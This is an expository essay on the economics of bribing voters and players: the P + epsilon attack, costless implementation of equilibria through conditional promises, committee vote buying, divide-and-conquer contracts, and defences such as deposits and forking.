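| Threshold public good, 50 of 99 needed | All 99 contribute | c | 99c |

To make "all defect" dominant in the 99-player game, the sponsor must promise each defector at least 10 when up to 48 others defect, and at least 1 when exactly 49 others do. The P + epsilon promise omits the second payment, although neither payment would ever come due.

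A defender of the group can use the same method more easily. Cooperating is worse than defecting only when 50 or more others defect, and then by 10. A promise to pay each cooperator 11 if the attack succeeds therefore makes cooperating strictly dominant. The promise doesn't need to cover the pivotal case, because a pivotal player already prefers to cooperate. Everyone cooperates, so the attack fails and the defender pays nothing.

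No promise can make cooperation dominant in the prisoner's dilemma without costing the sponsor money, because he has to pay each player 1 when both cooperate. He must also promise a cooperator at least 1 if her partner defects, and a little more than 1 makes cooperating strictly better in that case. Cooperating is then dominant, so both players cooperate and the sponsor pays 2 each time they play. Mutual cooperation raises the players' total, before his payments, from 2 to 4, so with these payoffs he spends exactly as much as they gain.

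*Cost and Complexity of Harnessing Games with Payments* (Eidenbenz, Pignolet and colleagues, 2011) gives a version in which the sponsor ends up better off. The police question two members of Al Capone's gang separately. If both stay silent, each serves one year for a minor crime. If both testify, each serves three. If only one testifies, he goes free and the other serves four. A third option is to confess, and if either does, both serve four. Testifying is the dominant strategy, so without a sponsor they serve six years between them.

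Capone wants both robbers to stay silent. Each could save himself a year in prison by testifying against a silent partner, so Capone promises each man the equivalent of one year in money if both stay silent. He promises two years' worth to a man who stays silent while his partner betrays him. Both stay silent, so Capone pays two years' worth of money in total, and their combined sentence falls by four years, from six to two.

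The police chief can do even better for himself. Once one robber confesses, the other serves four years whatever he does, so "both confess" is an equilibrium, though an unattractive one. The chief promises to take two years off a confessor's sentence if his partner testifies. If the partner stays silent, the confessor goes free with a reward worth another year. These promises make confessing dominant, so both men confess and serve eight years in total, and the chief does not have to deliver on either promise.

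Free promises can therefore make a group worse off as easily as better off. They determine which of a game's existing equilibria the players reach, but they can't create cooperation where each player gains by cheating.

When the target isn't an equilibrium, its price measures how much the players would gain by deviating from it. Li and colleagues apply this measure to a city that wants a robotaxi company and a public transport operator to run their services for the general good. The price is the company's gain from choosing its own fares and routes while the operator sticks to the plan, plus the operator's gain from changing its timetable while the company sticks to the plan. In a case study of Manhattan, they found that the main source of the conflict changed with the level of congestion.

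Fares can vary continuously, so this game isn't finite. Li and colleagues prove that the formula still holds if every player has a best reply, with a finite payoff, to anything the others might do. Those best replies are hard to work out on a real road network. A city that underestimates what an operator could gain by deviating will offer too little to prevent it.

### Randomised choices

The corollary extends to equilibria in which players randomise, but only if the sponsor can see the probabilities they use. Monderer and Tennenholtz suggest that this might be realistic for a system administrator who can read the programs that users submit.

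A sponsor who sees only the final choices can draw an outcome at random himself, using the equilibrium probabilities, and privately recommend to each player her action in it. He also promises a large payment to any player who follows her recommendation when somebody else doesn't. Following the recommendation is then dominant, so everyone follows it and he pays nothing.

The same method works for a *correlated equilibrium*, in which the recommendations to different players may depend on one another, provided that each player wants to follow hers if the others follow theirs. In the two-machine game, a sponsor might think it unfair to give the fast machine to player 1 every time. The game's randomised equilibrium treats the players alike, but each uses the fast machine with probability 0.8, so they collide 68% of the time and each expects only 3.6. If the sponsor instead tosses a coin to decide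 who gets the fast machine, they never collide and each expects 5. Promising 5 to a player who follows her recommendation when the other doesn't is enough to make following it dominant, and again the sponsor never has to pay.

### Players who learn

All of this assumes that players notice when an action is dominant. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) instead study players who adjust their behaviour over many rounds of the same game. The only assumption is that each player has vanishing regret, meaning that the gap between her average payoff and that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight shrinks to zero as the rounds go by.

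With such players, even an equilibrium costs the sponsor something to bring about. Whatever his fixed total budget, he can't be sure of moving them if the game runs for enough rounds. Players who ignore his offers and stay at a bad equilibrium lose at most his whole budget, which averages out to almost nothing per round over a long enough game.

A sponsor can make a target action strictly dominant in every round with a total budget that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In each round, the sponsor pays a small reward for playing the target action and compensates players when others deviate. In games where everyone moves once and simultaneously, the average payment over T rounds shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), ignoring constants that depend on the game. Multiplying the number of rounds by 10,000 therefore divides the average payment by 10.

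Zhang and colleagues also show that payments alone can't steer players to some randomised equilibria, so the sponsor must also give recommendations. Steering is harder in games with several moves in sequence if the sponsor sees only the moves players make, and not what they would have done in situations that didn't arise. A fixed limit on the payment in each round is then sometimes too low, but a limit that grows slowly with the number of rounds is enough.

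### Private information

A more serious difficulty arises when players know things about their own payoffs that the sponsor doesn't. Any outcome can be implemented at some price under complete information, but Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example with private information of an equilibrium that no sum of money can implement.

In their example, player 1 receives a private signal and then plays Up or Down. The equilibrium requires Up after one signal and Down after the other, and each choice is best for her as long as player 2 keeps to his own part. To make her part dominant, the sponsor must also cover the case in which player 2 unexpectedly plays Left:

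| Player 1's signal | Payoff to Up | Payoff to Down | Action the sponsor wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 7 | Up |
| Second | 5 | 4 | Down |

The sponsor sees only the action, so the amounts he promises for Up and for Down cannot depend on the signal. After the first signal, the promise for Up must exceed the promise for Down by at least 7. After the second, the promise for Down must exceed the promise for Up by at least 1, so no pair of promises satisfies both conditions.

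The price is still zero in one important family of games, Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auctions, which sell several goods at once. Each buyer reports what every bundle of goods is worth to her, and the auctioneer picks the division of the goods with the highest total reported value. In the basic version, each buyer pays the loss that her presence causes the others. With 20 goods there are about a million bundles, so it may be more practical for buyers to report values only for an agreed list of bundles. If the list has a suitable structure, reporting this way is an equilibrium.

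The sponsor can't check whether a buyer reports her true values, but he can see whether her report keeps to the list. He promises a large sum to each buyer who keeps to the list if any other buyer doesn't. Buyers could still lie about their values for the bundles on the list, but Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that they have no reason to if the auction is "frugal", meaning that it never gives a buyer goods that add nothing to the value she reported. Everyone then keeps to the list, so the sponsor pays nothing.

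### When several outcomes will do

A sponsor who would accept any of several outcomes needs promises under which every combination of undominated actions produces one of them. His cost is the most he could owe in any of those combinations. This can be much less than the cost of implementing a single outcome. Eidenbenz and colleagues give a game with four acceptable outcomes, where implementing any one alone costs 11 but implementing the set costs 2. The sponsor saves money because he no longer has to pay players to choose one acceptable action over another.

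Finding the cheapest promises for a set of outcomes is much harder. For a single outcome, the sponsor only has to look through each player's alternatives once. For a set, he must decide which acceptable actions will survive and which surviving action will dominate each one he wants to eliminate. The number of possible combinations grows quickly. Researchers suspected early on that this problem was NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for a huge class of other problems for which nobody knows one.

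Proving that the minimum cost is hard to compute took much longer than the first paper suggests. Monderer and Tennenholtz tried to prove it by turning logical formulas into games, so that a promise costing at most 2 would exist exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfied the formula. Eidenbenz and colleagues found that such promises also exist for formulas that no assignment satisfies, so the proof fails. They also found an error in the fast algorithm that Monderer and Tennenholtz had proposed for an easier version of the problem, in which every outcome in the set must survive. The algorithm raises a player's payments by the same amount throughout the set, and in one example it gives a cost of 5 where 3 is enough.

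*Complexity and Algorithms of K-implementation* (Deng, Tang and Zheng, 2016) gave a new proof for games with six players. Its proof for two players works only if an action also counts as dominated when a random mixture of other actions beats it. *Game Implementation* (2022) settled the remaining case by proving that the problem is NP-hard for two players under the ordinary definition of dominance, even if the sponsor only wants to know whether he can do it without paying anything. The version in which every outcome must survive is also NP-hard.

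Deng and colleagues had called the problem NP-complete, which means that it is NP-hard and that a correct answer always comes with evidence that someone can check quickly. They supported the second claim with only a brief remark, and the 2022 paper proves just the first. *Game Implementation* (2023), the published version, also reports a flaw in an algorithm by Eidenbenz and colleagues for games with few players and few actions, and repairs it for a large class of cases but not all.

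These results concern arbitrary games and arbitrary sets of acceptable outcomes. They do not hinder a sponsor who wants one particular outcome from a game as regular as the 99-player vote, because he can find the necessary promises in a table with three rows.

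## Paying for the decisive vote or for every vote

A sponsor can implement an equilibrium for free only if he can base each player's payment on what everyone in the group does. A real sponsor may see only how each person voted, or only the result. Dal Bó calculated what such limits cost a sponsor who wants to sway a committee, starting with the case where he can single out decisive votes.

### Three neighbours and a developer

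Three neighbours own a green space together and vote on whether to sell it cheaply to a developer, who would cover it in houses. Two "yes" votes are enough to approve the sale. Each neighbour loses θ if it goes through. Suppose θ is 100 and the developer would gain 250.

She promises each neighbour slightly more than 100 if he votes "yes" together with exactly one other neighbour, and nothing otherwise. That is the one case in which his "yes" is decisive, since the sale would fail without it. Each neighbour then faces these payoffs:

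| Other "yes" votes | Payoff to "no" | Payoff to "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Slightly above 0 |
| 2 | -100 | -100 |

Voting "yes" is never worse than voting "no" and is better in the middle row, so it is weakly dominant. All three neighbours vote "yes". The sale would then pass even if any one of them switched to "no", so nobody's vote is decisive and the developer owes nothing.

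Dal Bó's Proposition 1 states that, in general, a sponsor who knows the voters' losses, can pay for decisive votes and has the voters' trust can get the committee to approve her project for free. Proposition 2 adds that the decision is inefficient whenever she gains less than the voters lose in total. Here the neighbours lose 300 and the sponsor gains 250. A single owner who stood to lose 300 would have turned down any offer the sponsor could profitably make.

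Both results hold for larger committees and for any majority rule except unanimity, where every "yes" is decisive. In a committee of 99, the sponsor only has to make these promises to any 51 members. She needs 50 votes, so when all 51 vote "yes", none of their votes is decisive. If she approaches more members, she wins by more, so a lopsided vote is weak evidence of what the members want.

Threats that protect a single official may fail to protect a committee. Suppose a president tells a regulator that he will lose his job if he approves a bad project. A firm must then offer the regulator at least the value of the job. If the president makes the same threat to every member of a regulatory committee, the firm can promise to compensate members only if their votes are decisive, and it pays nobody.

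In the neighbours' game, "all vote no" is still an equilibrium, because a lone "yes" changes nothing and earns nothing. The developer can eliminate this equilibrium by adding a token payment for any "yes" that isn't decisive. Voting "yes" is then strictly dominant, and she makes three token payments.

The inefficiency is also partly due to the assumption that the sponsor can hand out money but can't demand it. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal 1999) studies a principal who trades with several agents and can make each deal depend on messages from the others. This principal achieves an efficient outcome and threatens anyone who deviates with the harshest possible punishment. A developer with such powers could threaten to build unless the neighbours paid her not to. They would pay up to 300, which is more than the 250 she would make from the houses, so the green space would survive at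 the neighbours' expense.

### Weaker and simpler promises

If exactly two neighbours vote "yes", the developer owes slightly more than 200 in total. Neighbours might doubt that she would pay more than the sale is worth to her, but her gain of 250 covers this total. Proposition 3 shows that she only needs to be able to afford the cheapest pair of voters, provided everyone knows what she has offered everyone else.

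Suppose the neighbours' losses are 60, 80 and 160, and the developer's gain is only 150. She promises the first two neighbours full compensation for a decisive "yes" and a token for any other "yes". She offers the third only a token for voting "yes". He can work out that the other two will vote for the sale and that he can't stop it, so he takes the token. Her promise to the first two is credible because she can afford to compensate them both, but when all three vote "yes", no vote is decisive and she pays only tokens. The developer therefore does better if the neighbours overestimate how much she wants the land, which is the reverse of the usual advice to a buyer.

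She may still pay nothing even if she doesn't know how much each voter would lose. If she knows that no neighbour would lose more than 500, for example, she can promise each of them slightly more than 500 for a decisive "yes", and she owes nothing if no vote is decisive.

A simpler promise, which pays for a "yes" vote whether or not it is decisive, costs the developer at least 200 by Proposition 4. She has to persuade two neighbours who fear that their votes will be decisive, so she must offer each of them enough to cover their whole loss, and she has to pay when they vote "yes". For a committee of N members, with N odd, the cost is at least θ(N + 1)/2.

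Under Proposition 5, payments that depend only on the committee's decision cost almost the same. She promises two neighbours slightly more than 100 each if the sale passes, however they vote. Both then want the sale and vote for it, so she pays slightly more than 200 in total. Under either scheme, she makes a profit and the neighbours as a group lose.

She might instead see how many people voted "yes" without knowing who they were. With three voters, that isn't enough to get approval for free. With five or more, she can make unanimous approval the only equilibrium in which voters don't randomise, at a negligible cost. The scheme pays certain voters when the "yes" side loses by particular margins, so that under any other outcome somebody wants to switch. Dal Bó doubts that it would work in practice, because every voter must know the whole scheme and reason through it, and other equilibria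 probably appear once voters randomise.

In the abstract of the version published in 2007, Dal Bó gives a key condition for influence at no cost: the ability to reward decisive votes differently.

### Open and secret ballots

So far, voters have cared only about the result and the money. A legislator may also suffer for his own vote, for instance by losing his seat. Let η be a voter's loss, measured in money, from voting "yes", whatever the result. If the sponsor gets all three votes, none is decisive and she pays each voter η. If she gets just two, both are decisive and she pays each of those voters θ + η. She must therefore spend at least the smaller of 3η and 2(θ + η) (Proposition 8).

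A secret ballot changes both sides of this calculation. Constituents who see only that a bad bill has passed will vote out the whole committee, so each member loses θ + η if it passes. The sponsor can't see the votes either, so she must pay two members for the result. With θ = 100 and η as the value of keeping office, her approximate costs are:

| Value of office (η) | Open ballot | Secret ballot |
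|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 100 | 300 | 400 |
| 200 | 600 | 600 |
| 300 | 800 | 800 |

The top row describes an ordinary citizen, who answers to nobody for her vote, so general elections should use a secret ballot. When members value their office highly, secrecy doesn't raise the sponsor's cost, while an open ballot lets constituents remove the members who took bribes and keep the rest. Dal Bó concludes that legislatures should usually vote openly, provided constituents can recognise a bad bill. A sponsor may also get round an open ballot by promising the money to the constituents themselves, as a government can with local public works.

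### Agreements among the voters

Promising one another beforehand to vote "no" doesn't help the neighbours if the developer has added her token payments, because "yes" is then strictly dominant and each neighbour does better by breaking his promise.

A binding agreement does help. Suppose that, before the developer makes her offers, the neighbours sign a contract under which anyone who votes "no" receives t/2 from each of the other two. A neighbour who switches from "no" to "yes" then loses t, on top of any effect on the sale. To get three "yes" votes, the developer must pay 3t, and to get only two she must pay 2(θ + t). If t is 90, the cheaper option costs 270, which is more than the sale is worth to her, so she gives up. The neighbours all vote "no", and their payments to one another cancel out. They need someone to enforce the contract and enough money to make it believable.

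A committee without those resources can protect itself through its rules. Dal Bó adds a stage after the developer's offers in which members vote secretly on whether the sale should require unanimity. She can't pay for votes that she can't see, so free influence is no longer possible. How much she must spend depends on how many members it takes to change the rule:

- If all three must agree to the change, she can block it by fully compensating one neighbour, at a cost of about 100.
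- If a majority can make the change, blocking it costs about 200.
- If any one member can make the change, she must compensate all three, at a cost of at least 300.

Only the last rule stops a developer with 250 to gain. It also gives every member a veto, which would paralyse a committee whose members disagree about ordinary business.

### Repairing the 99-player promise

Dal Bó's voters get no reward for matching the majority, so the developer has to compensate them only for bringing about a result they dislike. In the game DanielVarga describes, the P + epsilon promise does not include this compensation.

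The repair is to add it, by promising each defector slightly more than 1 if exactly 50 players defect, as well as 11 if the attack fails:

| Others who defect (k) | Cooperate | Defect, original promise | Defect, repaired promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 48 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 49 | 10 | 9 | Slightly above 10 |
| 50 to 98 | -1 | 9 | 9 |

Defecting is now better in every row, so it is strictly dominant. The equilibria with 50 cooperators and 49 defectors disappear, because each cooperator would now gain by defecting. When all 99 players defect, the attack succeeds with 49 votes to spare and the sponsor pays nothing. He would owe money only if at least 49 players failed to follow their dominant strategy.

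No payment is needed to make the equilibrium strict here, because "all defect" was already a strict equilibrium. The developer had to pay tokens to get strictness, because a neighbour who votes "no" when two others vote "yes" would otherwise lose nothing.

The extra promise depends on how much the attack harms each player. If a successful attack cost each player 40 instead of 1, the sponsor would have to promise each defector slightly more than 40 if exactly 50 players defect. He would owe more than 2,000 in that case, though he still expects to pay nothing.

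### 990, 491 or nothing

Now suppose the sponsor is limited to action-only payments. To make defecting strictly dominant, he must offer each player slightly more than 10 for defecting, because defecting is worse by 10 when up to 48 others defect. He owes this amount to every player even when everybody defects and nobody needs persuading, so the total is just over 99 × 10 = 990.

He doesn't have to give everyone a dominant strategy, however. If he publicly pays 50 players slightly more than 10 each, the other 49 can see that the attack will succeed and will defect for nothing. That costs just over 500. He can save a little more by putting the players in order and paying each just enough to defect if those before her defect and those after her don't. This is called *divide and conquer*, and Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, is one of its standard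 treatments. The payments are as follows:

1. The first player must be willing to defect alone. She needs slightly more than 10.
2. The second to the 49th players can count on between 1 and 48 other defectors. The attack would still fail, so each of them also needs slightly more than 10.
3. The 50th player can count on 49 others. She is pivotal and loses only 1 by defecting, so she needs slightly more than 1.
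4. The 51st to the 99th players can count on at least 50 others. They already prefer to defect and need nothing.

The total is just over 49 × 10 + 1 = 491. The method works because defecting never becomes less attractive as more players defect. If the sponsor pays a player enough to defect with the fewest other defectors she might face, she will also defect if there are more.

| What the sponsor promises | Players he pays | Total cost |
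|---|---|---|
| Slightly more than 10 to every defector | 99 | Just over 990 |
| Divide and conquer | 50 | Just over 491 |
| 11 if the attack fails, slightly more than 1 if exactly 50 defect | 0 | 0 |

Payments that depend only on the result can't make defecting dominant, however large they are. When at most 48 others defect, the attack fails whatever a player does, so she gets the same payment for either action and cooperating is still better by 10.

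Divide and conquer treats identical players differently, since some get 10, one gets 1 and the rest get nothing. *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2024) gives an example of three workers on a joint project, with effort costs of 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002. The lowest rewards that make them all work are 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004. These figures fit a project whose chance of success halves with each worker who shirks. The first worker's reward must make her willing to work even if the other two shirk, in which case her effort raises the chance of success only from 1/8 to 1/4. The third can rely on the others to work, so her effort raises it from 1/2 to 1.

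The scheme also depends on the payments being public. The 51st player defects without being paid because she knows that the sponsor has already paid 50 others. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, found that divide-and-conquer offers can't arise in equilibrium when each agent sees only her own offer and an unexpected offer doesn't change her beliefs about the others'. A promise that makes defecting dominant works even if offers are private, because each player needs to know only what the sponsor has promised her.

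Chan (2025), in a footnote to *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, explains why economists have studied the expensive schemes so closely even though the conditional promise is free and works in private. A principal who can make one agent's contract depend on what the others do can easily get the outcome she wants in most such models, but many real principals can only sign separate contracts with each agent.

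Chan's principal can charge agents as well as pay them, which would greatly reduce the sponsor's net cost in the 99-player game. Each of the last 49 players gains 10 by defecting once 50 others have defected. A sponsor who could charge them slightly less than 10 each for the right to defect would recover almost 490 of his 491, for a net cost of just over 1.

### When players are slightly unsure of the payoffs

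*Unraveling Coordination Problems* (Heijmans, 2023) also arrives at small payments, but it uses a *global game*, a model in which each player has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the payoffs. The sponsor offers action-only payments before anyone learns the true payoffs.

Suppose that defecting in the 99-player game brings an extra payoff x, which might be negative, and that the sponsor wants everyone to defect whenever x is above 0. A player whose estimate of x is well above 10 will defect whatever the others do. A player with a slightly lower estimate knows that many of the others probably have estimates high enough to defect, so defecting is attractive to her too. The same reasoning then applies to players with successively lower estimates. Similar reasoning applies in the other direction, starting from players whose estimates are so low that they are sure to cooperate. The result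 is a single cut-off, with players defecting if their estimates are above it and cooperating if they are below it.

A player exactly at the cut-off has no idea where her estimate ranks among the 99. She therefore considers every number of other defectors from 0 to 98 equally likely. Without a subsidy, her average gain from defecting when x = 0 is

(49 × (−10) − 1 + 49 × 10) / 99 = −1/99.

The two large terms cancel, leaving only the pivotal player's loss of 1. By Heijmans's formula, the sponsor can therefore move the cut-off to 0 by paying each defector about 1/99, or about 1 in total. This total equals the net cost for a sponsor who can charge the last 49 players.

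In Heijmans's two-player example, joining a project costs each player 6 and pays each 10 if both join. If staying out pays roughly nothing, a sponsor using divide and conquer must pay one player the full 6 to rule out every pessimistic belief. In the global game, each player at the cut-off thinks the other is equally likely to join or stay out, so a subsidy of 6 − 10/2 = 1 each is enough.

These low prices depend on the players' uncertainty about the payoffs. If all 99 players knew the payoffs exactly, "all cooperate" would still be an equilibrium, because nobody would give up 10 to earn a hundredth of a unit. The sponsor also gets less for his money, since everyone cooperates if x turns out to be below 0.

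### Small bribes to large majorities

Bribes to politicians are often tiny compared with what they buy. Rasmusen and Ramseyer (1994) try to explain why in *Cheap Bribes and the Corruption Ban*. In one of their cases, from the 1790s, several Georgia legislators took bribes of about $1,000 each to sell 35 million acres of state land far below its market price. All but two of them lost their seats at the next election.

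In Rasmusen and Ramseyer's example, a bill needs three votes out of five. A legislator loses 5 if he votes for it and it fails, and every legislator loses 10 if it passes. A legislator who expects the bill to pass anyway will sell his vote for almost nothing, while one who expects it to fail wants at least 5. If the bill is worth only 14 to the lobbyist, he can't afford three bribes of 5, so the bill may pass cheaply or fail, depending on what the legislators expect. Rasmusen and Ramseyer argue that if the bill is worth 80 to him, it is certain to pass and the bribes are still close to zero.

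Their payoff table, like DanielVarga's, has one column for the others voting "yes" and one for the others voting "no", so it omits the decisive vote. If exactly two others vote "yes", a legislator who joins them goes from 0 to a loss of 10, and a bribe of 5 won't persuade him. Bribes of 5 therefore allow an equilibrium in which two legislators vote "yes", three vote "no" and the bill fails. To exclude it, the lobbyist must be able to pay three legislators slightly more than 10 each, or about 30 in total. A bill worth 80 would justify that, but one worth 20 would not, even though it is sure to pass by Rasmusen and Ramseyer's rule.

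Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, fully account for the decisive vote and still find a reason for small bribes. Their buyer is limited to action-only payments and wants the proposal to pass even in the equilibrium that is worst for her. A committee of three needs two "yes" votes to pass the proposal. Each member privately knows his loss if it passes, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

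If she bribes two members, each is decisive whenever the other votes "yes", so she must offer each of them 1 to be sure of their votes, at a total cost of 2. If she bribes all three, the other two might already have provided the votes she needs. A member therefore accepts a bribe b if it exceeds his loss multiplied by the chance that he is decisive. Newman makes the same calculation for Bitcoin miners.

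Suppose members accept when their loss is below some cut-off v. The chance that exactly one of the other two accepts is 2v(1 − v), so a member at the cut-off needs a bribe of 2v²(1 − v). This bribe is largest at v = 2/3, where it equals 8/27. If the bribe offered is slightly higher, no cut-off below 1 can hold, and every member votes "yes". Three such bribes cost just over 8/9, less than half the price of two votes.

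A bribe of 30 to each of Dal Bó's three neighbours is enough only if they are uncertain about one another's losses. If each were known to lose exactly 100 from the sale, one could take the 30 and vote "yes" while the other two refused, since either of them would lose a net 70 by making the sale pass. When losses vary widely and are private, such an arrangement can't last.

Louis-Sidois and Musolff prove that, in larger committees, the number of equal bribes that minimizes the total cost is at least about one and a half times the number of votes needed, or the whole committee if it has fewer members than that. When 50 of 99 votes are needed, this number is at least 74. The total cost also grows more slowly than the committee, because each member of a larger committee is less likely to be decisive.

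The same consideration explains a disagreement about whether paying for votes costs less than paying for results. For Dal Bó's developer, the two cost almost the same. Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2008), in *Vote Buying*, find a large difference when two parties bid against each other. Up-front payments for votes are close to zero, while campaign promises, which are paid only if the party wins, can be substantial. Dekel and colleagues assume that voters sell to the highest bidder without considering the chance of being decisive, which is reasonable for a large election with some unpredictable voters. Such voters will sell their votes cheaply even to a party they dislike, but a campaign promise from that party has to outweigh their dislike of it. Dal Bó's developer must convince even a neighbour who is sure that his vote will be decisive, and that neighbour wants full compensation whether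 he is paid for his vote or for the result. Dekel and colleagues mention payments that depend on both the vote and the result, the type used in the P + epsilon attack, but don't analyse them.

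## Escrow, credibility and rival promises

The P + epsilon promise costs the sponsor nothing only if the players believe it. If they doubt it, or if enough of them fail to follow their dominant strategy, the sponsor may owe far more than the attack could have earned him.

### How much the sponsor must be able to pay

In the 99-player game, the most the sponsor could owe is 539, which falls due if the attack fails by a single vote. The repair adds a payment of slightly more than 1 per defector if exactly 50 defect. This would cost only about 50, so it doesn't raise the maximum. Under DanielVarga's rules, a successful attacker collects 1 from each of the 99 players, so the sponsor is risking 539 to gain 99.

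The sponsor can reduce his exposure slightly, but not below 490, because he must compensate each of the 49 defectors for the reward of 10 they give up. That is almost the same as the 491 that divide and conquer costs. With the conditional promise, the sponsor still needs to have the money, but he keeps it if the attack succeeds.

The players also need to know that the escrow holds enough money. Suppose it holds only 300 and divides it equally if it can't pay everyone in full. Ten defectors would still get 11 each, but 40 would get only 7.50 each and would wish they had cooperated. With 29 or 30 defectors, nobody gains by switching, so either outcome is an equilibrium in which the attack fails and the sponsor loses all 300. "All defect" is still an equilibrium too, as it was before he promised anything.

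Doubts about the sponsor's honesty have a similar effect. If players think he will pay with probability q, a promise of 11 is worth 11q, which beats the 10 from cooperating only if q is above 10/11, or about 91%. A small ε makes the scheme look cheap but leaves little room for distrust. If players think he is equally likely to pay or default, he must promise each of them more than 20, which raises his exposure above 980 and gives him more reason to default.

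They have good reason to doubt that the sponsor will pay, because the payment falls due when the attack has failed and the sponsor has gained nothing. Dal Bó's developer, by contrast, owes money for decisive votes only if the sale goes through.

### Reputation, escrow agents and smart contracts

Reputation is the only one of the three sources of credibility Buterin lists that ties up no money. It works if the sponsor would lose more than 539 by breaking his word. An anonymous attacker has no reputation to lose, and one who uses his own name may damage his reputation just by offering bribes.

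A third-party escrow removes the sponsor's temptation to default, because the money has left his hands. The players must instead trust the escrow agent to hold the full sum and count the votes correctly. The sponsor's only certain cost is the interest he forgoes. At 5% a year, locking up 539 for a week costs about 0.5, so the obstacle for most would-be attackers is raising the money.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out automatically when stated conditions are met. Anyone can inspect its balance and rules, so the players do not have to trust an agent. This was still a plan when Buterin described the attack in January 2015, because Ethereum did not launch until that July. The contract also needs proof of how each player voted, which votes on a blockchain usually provide. Ethereum Foundation's *On Anti Pre Revelation Games* (2015) points out that blockchains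 enforce agreements so well that it is very hard for designers to stop voters from colluding in a provable way.

The players still have to trust the code. Kleros, the blockchain court, has seen attackers offer its jurors bribes through smart contracts, and discusses the problem in *Doges On Trial Curated List Observations Part 2*. A juror who hasn't studied the program can't rule out a bug, or a trapdoor that lets the attacker avoid paying. Reputable auditors often check smart contracts, but jurors have little reason to trust an auditor the attacker has hired.

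For a large target, the most a briber could owe can far exceed the expected cost. Newman calculates the cost of an attack that rewrites about a day of Bitcoin's history, assuming that miners with 60% of the computing power will take bribes. The attacker pays for each block, and pays most when the outcome is in doubt, because one miner's choice matters most then. He expects to spend a little under 12,200 bitcoin, or $310 million at the time. In the worst case, he would owe about 2.35 million bitcoin, or $60 billion, more than 190 times as much. Newman suggests that the attacker might be able to insure against this, though he would probably struggle to find an insurer. He would also have to pay in some other currency, because a successful attack could make bitcoin worthless.

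Smaller miners are also disproportionately cheap to bribe. A miner half the size of another has half as much to lose if Bitcoin collapses and is about half as likely to change the result. She therefore needs only about a quarter of the compensation, though she supplies half the computing power.

### Defences that raise the exposure

Paul Sztorc, who designed a voting system called Truthcoin, proposed that voters put down large deposits and that those in the minority forfeit more the closer the vote. Minority voters would lose little in a landslide and their whole deposits in an almost even split.

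Suppose each of the 99 players deposits 200, and each member of a minority of m loses m/49 of that deposit. A player who defects along with 48 others now loses her deposit of 200 as well as her reward of 10, so the sponsor must promise her more than 210 in that case. His exposure rises from 490 to 49 × 210 = 10,290. If the forfeited deposits go to the majority, as in the scheme Buterin (2015) describes in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, she also gives up a share of the other defectors' deposits worth about 184, and the exposure rises to about 19,300.

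The attack still costs nothing if it succeeds, and the deposits then help the sponsor because anyone who votes truthfully is penalised. But he must first show that he could afford to lose about 19,300 for the sake of 99. Buterin suggested in his first post that designers might be comfortable assuming that no attacker has enough money to do this.

Another proposal lets each round of voting decide who earned rewards in the previous round. By default, voters in round N + 1 reward only those who voted correctly in round N, both on the question itself and on who deserved rewards for round N − 1. To protect his supporters in one round, an attacker must control the next round and every round after it, so in theory he needs an unlimited deposit.

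Buterin gave two reasons for doubting this. The first is that the chain is fragile. The attacker can choose one round in the distant future and pay everyone in it slightly more than P whatever the result, which would cost him about 990 in the 99-player game. Voters in the round before can foresee this, so they expect rewards for siding with the attacker. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round back to the present, so the attacker can corrupt thousands of rounds by paying for one.

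The second is that future money is worth less than present money, so the deposit is very large rather than infinite. At an interest rate of 0.1% per round, an endless series of rounds is worth about 1,000 times as much as a single round, and the exposure is about 490,000. A designer can get the same protection from Sztorc's scheme by asking each voter for a deposit of 10,000, without relying on what voters expect to happen years from now.

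In the second post, Buterin decided that raising the amount of money an attacker must put up was not enough, because investors might provide billions of dollars for an attack they were sure would succeed. His alternative gives a lone honest voter a way to win. Deposits stay frozen for an hour after a vote, and anyone can "raise the alarm" by staking 50 times the normal reward P. The system then splits into two copies, one for each answer, with separate currencies, and users choose which copy to use. In the copy where the alarm was right, whoever raised it gains 50P, truthful voters receive 5P, and other voters lose 10P.

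If everyone else lies, a voter who votes truthfully and raises the alarm therefore earns 55P instead of P. "Everybody lies" is no longer an equilibrium, so a sponsor can't implement it for free. With 99 voters and a reward of 10, Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula puts the price of implementing it at 99 × 540 = 53,460, which the sponsor would actually have to pay. This depends on users recognising the false copy and abandoning it. Buterin expects the market to help, because the currency of the copy that liars control should sell for less.

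### When a defender makes the opposite promise

Suppose a defender of the group promises each cooperator 11 if the attack succeeds, while the attacker's original promise still stands. Both sponsors have full escrows, and the players know about both offers:

| Others who defect (k) | Payoff to cooperating | Payoff to defecting | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 48 | 10 | 11 | Defect, by 1 |
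| 49 | 10 | 9 | Cooperate, by 1 |
| 50 to 98 | 10 | 9 | Cooperate, by 1 |

Each sponsor pays his supporters only if they lose, so every player now wants to be in the minority. If 48 or fewer defect, any cooperator would gain by defecting, and if 50 or more defect, any defector would gain by cooperating. So the only equilibria in which nobody randomises have exactly 49 defectors. The attack then fails by one vote, and the attacker owes the full 539.

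If the attacker also promises slightly more than 1 to each defector when exactly 50 defect, a pivotal player prefers to defect. The equilibria then have exactly 50 defectors, and the attack succeeds. The attacker pays just over 50 to gain 99, and the defender owes 49 × 11 = 539. The defender could reply with a similar bonus for cooperators when exactly 49 players defect.

Players who can't communicate can't agree on who will be in the minority. With the original promises, there is one equilibrium in which they all defect with the same probability, about 0.495. The attack succeeds about 46% of the time, and whichever sponsor loses pays about 500. The attacker has a 46% chance of gaining 99 and a 54% chance of losing about 500, for an expected loss of about 224.

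The players don't profit from this contest. Cooperating pays exactly 10 in every row of the table, so each player expects 10, the same as without either sponsor. The sponsors' money replaces rewards that the system no longer pays, because nearly half the group is now in the minority.

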